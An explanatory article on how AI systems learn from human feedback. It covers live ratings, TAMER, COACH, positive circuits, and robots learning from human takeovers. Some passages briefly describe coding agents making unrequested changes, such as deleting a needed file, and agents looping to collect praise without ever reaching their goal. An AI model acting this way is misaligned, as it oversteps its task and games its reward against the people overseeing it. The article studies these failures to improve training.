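# Feedback in the moment and after the fact: what each teaches a model

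## What counts as feedback in the moment and after the fact?

Human feedback is one of the signals developers use to train AI systems. People watch, correct or grade what a system does, and a training procedure uses their reactions to change how the system behaves later. Researchers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs, chat assistants and, more recently, software agents, which are language models that use tools such as a file editor or a command line.

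In-the-moment feedback is a judgement, correction or stop that a person gives while the system is still acting, or before anyone knows the results of its action. After-the-fact feedback comes once the run is over, from a person who may or may not know its results. A shopper's rating of an assistant at the end of a chat, before the parcel arrives, fits both definitions because the chat is over but its results are still unknown. "Timing" therefore covers several questions, including whether the run is over and whether its results are known. A single run of a coding agent is enough to show how these questions differ.

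Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up an old project and then leaves. The agent works for 20 steps. At step 7 it deletes a file that looks unused but is needed by the program. At step 19 it runs the project's tests, which fail, and at step 20 it writes a closing message. The developer comes back an hour later. Mishaps of this general sort are not rare. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) ran automatic classifiers over about 43,000 runs of coding agents at Meta and found unrequested changes in 6.6% of them.

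### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a score for its behaviour. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to everything it might write or do next. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, after which the task restarts, and a trajectory is the full record of that run. Nanda and colleagues divide a coding agent's trajectory into steps, each made up of the agent's reasoning, its action (usually a call to a tool) and the observation that comes back.

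The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes it settles on heating the room when the room is cold. The quantity it learns to raise is the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onward and usually counts later ones for less:

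$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts now. Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of −1 when the tests fail at step 19 and 0 at every other step. With γ = 1, the return at step 7 is −1. With γ = 0.9, it is about −0.28 (−0.9¹²), because the failure comes 12 steps later. With γ = 0, it is 0, so such a learner, which researchers call myopic, gets no sign that anything was wrong with the deletion.

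Because discounting works per step, the length of a step matters as much as γ. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point to an earlier system with 5-millisecond steps, in which a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its weight even though γ was 0.99.

The return doesn't reliably show which action caused a failure. With γ = 0.9, the harmless action at step 18 has a return of −0.9, worse than the −0.28 of the deletion that caused the failure, only because it came later. Working out which earlier action was responsible for a signal is the problem of credit assignment. One remedy is to calculate each action's advantage, which is the expected return after the action minus the policy's average return from the same situation. Suppose the agent had an 80% chance of passing the tests before step 7 and a 10% chance after the deletion. Without discounting,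 its expected return falls from −0.2 to −0.9, so the deletion has an advantage of −0.7. If steps 8 to 18 leave the chance of passing at 10%, their advantage is zero. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

In practice nobody knows those percentages, and estimating them takes a lot of computation. Lambert describes a common shortcut, which is to run the model several times on the same task and compare each run's reward with the average of the others. If two runs out of four pass, a failing run scores −1 against an average of −1/3 for the other three, so its advantage is −2/3. All 20 of its steps receive −2/3, including the sensible ones. The shortcut works tolerably for short answers, but agents now take from 10 to more than 100 turns in a run, according to Zhang (2026) in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey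 of credit assignment for language models. If an agent calls the wrong tool at turn 3 and then does dozens of things right, Zhang notes, the shortcut penalises all of these actions equally.

### From people's choices to a reward

Few people could write a formula for a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices instead. People compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts these choices, and then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For chat assistants, Lambert describes an earlier round of training that teaches the model to answer requests, and a penalty during RLHF for drifting too far from that starting point. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the reward model.

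*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds on average to choose. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest.

To get from choices to numbers, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let R be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of a clip. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

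$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

For example, suppose a person compares two clips of three steps each. The reward model gives the steps of clip A 0.5, 1 and 0.5, a total of 2, and those of clip B 1, −1 and 1, a total of 1. With a difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. The chance would be 95% if the difference were 3, and 50% if the totals were equal. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the actual choices as probable as possible. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B.

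Only the difference between totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Adding 10 to both totals doesn't change the prediction, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is obviously better. With that correction, the predicted chance that a person prefers a given clip never rises above 95%.

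Because the formula adds up the scores of a clip's steps, clip B would receive the same probability if each of its steps scored one third. A single comparison therefore does not show which step the person disliked. The reward model can solve this credit assignment problem only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. According to Lambert, standard RLHF for chat treats a whole reply as one action with one reward, usually with γ = 1, so it does not try to identify which part of the reply the person disliked.

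### Four questions inside "timing"

Feedback differs in when the person judges, what they know at the time, how much behaviour they judge, and whether and how the feedback affects the rest of the run. These four things vary independently, although people group them together in everyday talk of "live" and "delayed" feedback.

Feedback given after the fact can be detailed. Step-by-step grades for a model's reasoning usually go to solutions that the model has already finished. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an even finer method, reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well things are going at each instant. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) also works in fine detail from recorded runs, in this case of coding agents. Its dataset holds 6,923 decision points from these runs, each located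 just before an agent carries out a proposed action. In the failed runs, they include the points where an error began to spread, which a person watching live could only have guessed.

How much behaviour each judgement covers is a separate choice. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort feedback along nine dimensions. One of these ranges from a single state or action, through segments and whole episodes, to an agent's overall behaviour. Judging whole episodes gives people context but leaves the learner with credit assignment, which means working out which steps led to the result. Judging single steps makes learning easier, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that it is often tedious or impractical for the people doing it.

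Two ratings of the same conversation can differ only in what the evaluator knows. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings made at the end of a conversation with a shopping assistant with ratings made after the evaluator had also seen a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Both kinds of rating come after the conversation and cover all of it. The early rating is a foresight judgement, based on what the evaluator expects to happen, and the later one is a hindsight judgement.

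Feedback can change the current run without training the model. A developer who types "leave that file alone" changes the agent's next action at once, because the agent chooses each action based on everything in the trajectory so far, including new messages. But the model's parameters stay the same, so it will make the same mistake in tomorrow's session unless someone later trains it on the record. A thumbs-down that goes straight into a log doesn't affect the run, but it can lead to later training or repairs. Nanda and colleagues at Meta carefully reviewed hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, though the users never saw the review.

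Whether feedback comes in the moment or after the fact depends on what counts as the run. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between coding agents and open-source developers who had agreed to the logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. Such a message is feedback after the fact if the run is a single turn, but feedback in the moment if the run is the whole session.

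When people can speak up at any time and don't, a designer can interpret their silence as agreement. Metz and colleagues point out that the feedback people do volunteer then needs a different weight from answers to a direct request. Interpreting silence as agreement would be badly wrong for the coding agent, because nobody was there to object at step 7.

### Five records of one run

A developer who had stayed to watch could have reacted to the deletion in several ways, each leaving a different record. One is a live rating, where the developer presses a thumbs-down button. This records a number and a time, probably a moment after the deletion because people need time to react. Knox and Stone handle the delay by spreading each press over several recent actions, so steps 6 and 8 would receive some of the penalty for step 7. The press doesn't show what the agent should have done, and the agent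 continues working.

In a takeover, the developer takes the keyboard when the agent proposes the deletion, finds where the program uses the file, keeps the file, and hands control back. The record now pairs a situation with the action a person chose in it, which a model can learn to copy. In a stop, the developer blocks the command or halts the run, so the record shows only a situation and a refused action, with no alternative action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists emergency stops among the supplementary kinds of feedback, which help to fit a reward model alongside other kinds but are not enough alone.

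Because the developer was away, the run can receive only after-the-fact feedback. In a transcript review, a colleague reads all 20 steps and marks each one. Knowing that the tests failed at step 19, the colleague can trace the failure back to step 7 and mark the steps in between as reasonable. The developer's feedback is less detailed. After an hour, the developer returns, sees the failed tests and either gives the whole run a thumbs-down or discards the changes without comment. Users often discard code this way. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents wrote remained in the versions users saved, mainly because people chose not to keep the rest. Discarded code is weak evidence of a mistake, though, since people also change their minds about what they want. A verdict that arrives an hour late also comes after the episode has ended, so it can train the model only if someone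 has kept the trajectory and attaches the verdict to it.

| Feedback | When the person judges | What the person knows | What the judgement covers | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live rating | Just after step 7 | The file is gone; the tests have not run | A few recent steps | None |
| Takeover | At step 7 | What the agent proposes to do | The steps the person replaces | The person's actions replace the agent's |
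| Stop | At step 7 | What the agent proposes to do | One proposed action | The action or the whole run ends |
| Transcript review | After step 20 | The tests failed | Each step separately | None |
| Later verdict | An hour later | The tests failed, and anything found since | The whole run | None |

Taking over or stopping the agent at step 7 saves the file, but it also prevents the test failures that the missing file would have caused, so the record of this run cannot confirm that the developer was right to step in. If the developer only rates the step live, the agent continues to step 19, and the failed tests confirm the thumbs-down.

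## What does a model learn from praise and blame given while it acts?

What a model learns from a live thumbs-up or thumbs-down depends on how the designers of its training program interpret that feedback. They could treat it as a grade for the last few actions, a sign that the agent is doing better or worse than usual, or reward for the agent to collect. Researchers have built agents on each assumption, mostly in small games and on simple robots, and the same feedback can lead to quite different behaviour.

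### Presses as grades: TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches an agent play a game and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent ignores the game's own score. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive person considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. For example, a developer who objects to a deleted file is thinking of the tests that will fail later. Because the feedback already accounts for those effects, the agent can be myopic and look for the action that will please the person now.

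At every time step, the program adds up any new presses and divides the total among recent actions. It then adjusts a model that predicts the person's presses from the situation and the action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't need to experiment at random, because if the person keeps punishing an action, that action's predicted approval falls below another's and the agent tries the other one. When nobody presses anything, the program skips the adjustment, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

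Each action's share of a press is the probability that the person was reacting to it:

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here f is the assumed distribution of reaction delays, and the action began t_i seconds before the press and ended t_{i−1} seconds before it. One of the test games was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. The car takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to grade actions one by one. Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 200 to 600 milliseconds was equally likely. If a person presses "good" just as an action ends, the shares are:

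| When the action took place, before the press | Part between 200 and 600 ms | Share of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | None | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

When a person presses the button to praise the model, the latest action gets no credit and the three before it share it all. Suppose the model keeps a separate score for each action, all the scores are 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. The model predicted 0 and the press was worth 1, so the error is 1, and the three scores rise by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075 according to each action's share of the credit. At least two of these actions probably didn't deserve it. But over many presses, the score of the action the person likes rises more than the others' scores, because different actions surround it each time.

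TAMER agents learned quickly but didn't become very good. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents averaged about 66 lines per game. One program that learned from the game's score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

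### Presses as comparisons with past behaviour: COACH

TAMER works best if a person gives the same action roughly the same grade each time. Knox and Stone suspected that people raise their standards as an agent improves, so they chose a model that keeps adjusting to new feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) directly tested whether feedback depends on what the agent has been doing in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

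Researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the workers moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise), but the dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds, one group saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, another saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

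Everyone saw the same first step in that round, but people who had seen the bad dog rated it +9.8 on average, while those who had seen the alright dog rated it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog rated it −10.8. The bad-dog group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

One group praised the same step that the others blamed. A fixed reward can't explain this difference, but an advantage, which measures an action against what the agent usually does, can explain most of it. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about +5 for a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, about −5 for a dog that nearly always takes the best route, and 0 for a dog that always takes the detour. People who had seen the alright dog, which always took the detour,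 should therefore have given ratings near 0, but they gave negative ones. They may have been punishing the dog for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that an advantage also fits the way good trainers work. They give less praise once an action has become a habit, react more strongly to bigger changes, and praise a half-right action early on but punish it later. In their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), each piece of feedback f changes the policy directly:

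$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The parameters θ determine π(s,a), the probability of taking action a in situation s, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more probable. Praise moves θ in that direction and blame moves it the other way. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent trying likely actions more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to deep neural networks.

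MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For each press of a feedback button, the program gave the most credit to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and progressively less to the actions before it. With an ordinary press, an action one second before that one received about 21% as much credit. With the stronger "+4" button, an action one minute before it received about 83% as much. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

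TAMER learned three of the five behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it moved forward.

TAMER forgets because it treats the size of a reward as a grade. Suppose the rapid presses had taught the model to predict 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. A single press is a grade of 1, so it lowers the prediction for staying still, and once that falls below 3 the robot moves. With COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The only trainer in these robot tests was one of the researchers, who used techniques that suit COACH, so the overall comparison is weak evidence, but the forgetting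 follows from how TAMER works.

COACH can also go wrong if people don't give the kind of feedback it assumes. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can settle on a poor policy when trainers either give an immediate reward for each action or simply mark it right or wrong, because it ignores the discount factor. For example, suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH would learn to go left regardless. Shah and colleagues proved that a modified version converges with immediate rewards, right-or-wrong marks and advantages, provided the feedback is consistent, though people's feedback often isn't.

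### Presses as reward to collect: positive circuits

Most reinforcement learning agents add up future reward, usually with a discount factor of at least 0.9. If they could do the same with praise, a person could reward an agent for reaching a goal and let it find the route. Knox and Stone studied this in six experiments in 2014 and found that people's generous praise interferes with this approach.

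People mostly give positive feedback. Knox and Stone cite an earlier experiment in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst. In their own earlier data, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight people who trained Tetris agents gave more praise even though their agents couldn't clear 10 lines in a game.

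To see why this is a problem, suppose a person gives an average of +0.5 per step and the goal is five steps away. Walking to the goal earns 2.5, or about 2.45 with a discount factor of 0.99, and then the episode ends. Walking in circles forever earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

The agent therefore does better by never arriving. Even if the person gives +10 for the final step, walking to the goal earns only about 11.6. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns net praise a positive circuit. With a discount factor of 1, its value is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it.

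Knox and Stone tested this with online workers who taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid. The shortest route took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds per move. As in TAMER, the robot predicted the trainer's presses, but it planned ahead to collect as much predicted praise as possible. It updated its plan about 40 times per move and its planning was close to optimal, so failures came from what it was trying to maximise, not from poor planning. Trainers were randomly assigned to robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after five arrivals at the water or 300 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten in each group.

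Robots with higher discount factors did worse. Significantly fewer robots reached the water all five times with a discount factor of 1 than with 0 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.9 was also significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. In each group, the robots that never reached the water were those with the highest ratio of praise to blame.

Two-thirds of the trainers gave more praise than blame overall, but most of those whose robots had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave more blame. One trainer in the 0.9 group complained that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. The reward models learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained a positive circuit, a loop of behavior that earns net positive reward each time it is repeated. Half of the models from trainers who mostly punished also contained one.

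Knox and Stone found the same pattern in Mountain Car, using reward models from 19 people who had trained agents for the 2009 study. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with a discount factor of 0.99. These people had trained myopic agents, though, and might have given different feedback to agents that planned ahead.

One solution is myopic learning, in which the discount factor is 0. Praise the agent could earn later by going in circles then doesn't count, so the trainer only has to approve of the right move more than the wrong ones. But the trainer has to teach the agent what to do in each situation.

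The other solution is to remove the episodes. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start and continues to collect praise. If every step earns 0.5, walking to the water and starting again is worth 50, the same as circling, so a little extra praise for good moves is enough to make walking to the water the better plan. In general, when the task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the value of every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best. When the task has episodes, adding a positive constant favours plans that take longer.

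Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment without episodes, with 107 trainers after exclusions. Success rates were now generally high for all discount factors below 1 and did not differ significantly. They report that this was the first time an agent had successfully learned from human reward while giving substantial weight to distant rewards.

Looking ahead also changed what the robots learned. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained robots from each of ten cells that were off the best route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 robots with a discount factor of 0.9 and none with lower ones. Besides learning which moves people approve of, as a myopic robot does, a robot that looks ahead can learn where those moves are supposed to lead. Some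 of the difference in the first test could be because robots with different discount factors visited different cells during training.

Trainers could also avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, because the agent would then try to end the episode as soon as possible. But this works only if reaching the goal is the quickest way to end it. In another version of the grid, Knox and Stone put a pit closer to the start than the water, so a robot that receives constant punishment does best by jumping into the pit.

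Removing episodes worked less well when the robot couldn't update its whole plan at every step, as is usually the case in larger tasks. In one experiment, the program mainly updated its estimates for cells near the robot. The robot then took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 when the program updated every cell. This was probably because the estimates for all cells started at 0 and praise raised those for familiar cells, so the robot stayed near them. Knox and Stone therefore recommended myopic learning for practical use and treated looking further ahead as a research problem.

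### Learning from users' presses during a game

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, applied myopic learning to an agent that follows written instructions. In their game, CerealBar, a person and an agent move around a 3D world and collect matching sets of cards. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carries them out.

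The program gave an action a reward of +1 or −1 based on the presses that followed it, after subtracting 0.2 seconds from the time of each press to allow for reaction time. Only 63% of actions received a reward this way. For the rest, the program usually copied the reward from the next action that had one, up to eight actions later, which raised the share to 82%. The agent had first learned from games between people. After each round of play, Suhr and Artzi retrained it on all the data so far and released the new version to users.

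The longer of Suhr and Artzi's two experiments had 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions. Other workers judged that the agent carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly at the start and 82.1% by the end. Some of this improvement came from people learning how to instruct the agent. To measure this effect, Suhr and Artzi released the first and last versions side by side without telling users which was which. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%, so about a fifth of the improvement came from the users.

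The second experiment compared training methods over five rounds. The main version started at 70.6% and reached 81.0% by the fourth round. A version that discarded all negative feedback reached 76.8%, so blame was useful even though users gave it much less often than praise. Another version, with about a quarter as much data from games between people, improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but users rated only 2% of its first-round games positively. Live feedback was roughly as useful as new examples of people playing, since the main version did as well as one trained only on such examples while using less than half as many of them.

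In the longer experiment, the share of actions that received positive feedback rose from 44.9% to 60.3% as the agent improved. This seems to conflict with the idea that trainers gradually stop praising good behaviour. People may have kept praising correct responses because each new instruction was a new task.

### From live ratings to comparisons

More recent work has returned to agents that look ahead. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people rate agents in three video games for up to ten minutes per game. People rated continuously by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing buttons. The program shifted the ratings back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the game's own reward. The discount factor was 0.99.

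In two of the games, the agent moved through a maze to find treasure or chase an opponent. Agents trained by the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30% higher in these games than agents trained without human feedback. Across all 50 people, success rates were up to 40 points higher than with an improved version of Deep TAMER, which uses a neural network to predict people's feedback from images. In the third game, bowling, all the methods performed similarly.

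This is consistent with the earlier findings about positive circuits. The maze games took away 1 point per step and gave 10 for reaching the target. Since ratings ranged from −1 to 1, even constant praise could at most cancel the step penalty, so the agent couldn't gain by going in circles. The comparison doesn't show whether looking ahead helped, because GUIDE also differed from Deep TAMER in its rating scale and its use of the game's reward.

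Once the people leave, GUIDE continues training the agent with a model of their ratings. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reports a weakness in this approach. In the recorded ratings, people often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to go straight for the goal. This would fit the results of the dog experiment, although tiredness and lapses of attention could also make ratings inconsistent.

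Their solution is to compare ratings only with others from about the same time. Suppose a person first rates wandering at 0.4 and approaching the treasure at 0.8, but later rates them at −0.5 and 0.2. A model trained on the raw ratings would learn that early wandering was better than a late approach to the treasure. If it compared only ratings from the same period, it would learn that approaching the treasure was better than wandering both times.

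Pref-GUIDE takes ten short clips from a five-second period and compares their ratings in all 45 possible pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it counts the pair as a tie. It then fits a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RLHF, although nobody has directly compared the clips.

With ratings from the 15 people who did best on the cognitive tests, this worked better than GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on each pair. The vote gave the best results overall and, in both maze games, beat a detailed reward that experts had designed by hand. Ji and Chen used existing recordings and changed only the training after people had left, so their results don't show whether comparisons would also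 help while someone is still giving feedback.

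## What does a model learn when a person takes over?

When a person takes over, the model gets actions to copy, which a rating doesn't provide. Roboticists turned to takeovers because robots trained only on demonstrations kept failing in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

The simplest way to teach a robot, called behaviour cloning, is to record people doing the task by remote control and fit a policy that predicts what they did in each situation. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a post from a robotics company, explains why this often fails. A small mistake, such as placing the gripper slightly to one side, puts the robot in a situation a little different from those in its training data. The robot is then more likely to make a bigger mistake, and the errors compound until the task fails.

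Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping at each step and can't recover once it has slipped. On average, it will spend about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the time off course. A robot that recovered at once would average 0.1 steps off course in the shorter run and 0.2 in the longer one.

To learn how to recover, a robot needs examples from the situations it gets itself into. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), a way to collect them. The robot acts on its current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The program adds these labels to the earlier demonstrations, fits a new policy and repeats the process.

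Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a drawback of DAgger for human experts. The method carries out their actions only some of the time, which is like steering a car whose wheel often has no effect. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), in which a person watches the robot, can take full control at any moment and hands it back when it is safe. The policy then learns to copy what the person did.

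### Three signals in one takeover

Suppose a self-driving car starts to drift at step 60 of a 100-step run, and the person watching steers it back during steps 70 to 79. HG-DAgger learns only from those ten steps. But the takeover at step 70 also implies that the car did something wrong shortly before, and the lack of a takeover in steps 1 to 59 implies that its driving was acceptable until then.

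In 2020, Spencer and colleagues built Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) around these two implied judgements. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the program learns a cost function, which scores how bad an action is in a given situation. The method counts actions shortly before a takeover as bad and actions that led to no takeover as good. The policy then learns to copy the corrections and keep its predicted cost low.

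All three signals can mislead. The person may correct the robot clumsily, or may not have been paying attention while it drove alone. The mistake may also have happened before the window. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, at the wrong angle and then struggles to insert it into an espresso machine. If a person takes over during the insertion, a program that marks the last few actions as mistakes will mark the insertion and miss the bad grasp.

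### Copying corrections or learning from results

Reinforcement learning can also treat a takeover as a punishment, as RLIF, by Luo, Dong and colleagues, does. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes RLIF as giving negative reward to the situations just before a takeover. This signal depends only on the person's decision to step in, so a person could also provide it by stopping the run without making a correction.

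HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues, adds the person's actions to the robot's own experience and rewards the robot for completing the task. It stores corrections and demonstrations separately and draws on them as often as on the robot's own attempts, because they contain most of the early successes. It learns from the results which actions are worth repeating, rather than treating the corrections as right.

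Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on real robot arms with a blend of the two approaches, SiLRI. Their idea is that people are reliable in some situations and not in others. For example, they pick up a decorative knot in much the same way every time, but their movements vary a lot when they try to hang it on a small hook. SiLRI trains the policy π to make this quantity as small as possible in each situation s:

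$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert^2}{\lambda(s)+1}$$

Q is the estimated future reward for the policy's action, β(s) is the action a person would typically take, and λ(s) is the weight on copying it. If λ is 0, only the reward matters. If λ is 4, copying has 80% of the weight. The program raises λ where the policy's actions differ too much from people's, and it allows a larger difference where people's actions vary more.

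After training, Zhao and colleagues tested each robot 15 times per task, then another 15 times while moving the object during the attempt. The table gives the success rate without and then with this disturbance.

| Task | HG-DAgger (copies corrections) | HIL-SERL (learns from results) | SiLRI (blend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, then 7% | 93%, then 33% | 100%, then 93% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 53%, then 27% | 27%, then 20% | 67%, then 47% |
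| Hang a knot | 53%, then 27% | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, then 27% | 47%, then 27% | 87%, then 80% |

HG-DAgger did best in the first ten minutes of training, but its success rate on the knot later fell to 40% as people added more flawed corrections. Zhao and colleagues attribute its poor results under disturbance to overfitting to a limited set of situations, the problem DAgger was meant to solve. HIL-SERL had performed better in earlier work, where objects moved by less than 10 cm. In this study, objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction and the robots could rotate freely, so the robots had far more to explore.

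Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on closing a bin with different parts of the method removed. Without copying, the robot reached a similar success rate about 13 minutes later. Without reward, it did much worse. With a fixed weight on copying, it learned quickly at first but got worse as more flawed corrections came in. Copying therefore mainly saved time, and learning from reward let the robot do better than the people correcting it. They also found that stepping in at every minor mistake slowed training and made the policy rely too much on help, so they gave operators rules about when to intervene.

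### Takeovers in a commercial robot model

Physical Intelligence trains a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the company's post, describes how the model learns from demonstrations, takeovers and practice. After each run, a person marks whether it succeeded. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action.

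Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain. Ten steps later, 90 should remain. If the function now predicts 85, the robot is five steps ahead of expectations and the advantage is +5. If it predicts 110, the advantage is −20. The program can trace a failed insertion back to a bad grasp this way, provided the prediction gets worse when the robot makes the grasp.

The program labels an action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns from both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input, and receives the positive label when deployed. But the program always labels corrections positive, whatever the value function predicts, which Amin and colleagues consider reasonable if experts always give good corrections.

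The program can also keep the rest of a run that contained a takeover. The value function learns from what the robot and the person did together, so if a person rescues a run and it succeeds, the function may assign a higher value to the situation before the rescue than it would for a robot working alone.

In each of two rounds, Amin and colleagues collected 600 box-assembly runs without help and 360 with takeovers. By the end, the robot was assembling twice as many boxes per hour. This result doesn't separate the effect of takeovers from that of practice. In other experiments, robots improved without any takeovers. One folded 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 runs. Another, which had often folded shirts with the collar facing down, succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 runs.

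Amin and colleagues conclude that takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes and showing robots solutions they wouldn't find alone. They are less useful for details such as speed, partly because taking control disrupts the run and even experts correct unevenly. Physical Intelligence's later work also emphasizes practice. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to delicate steps such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The company also uses takeovers to measure how well a robot works alone. It reports that adding data from Weave, a partner company, to its training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry.

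### When the person steps in late

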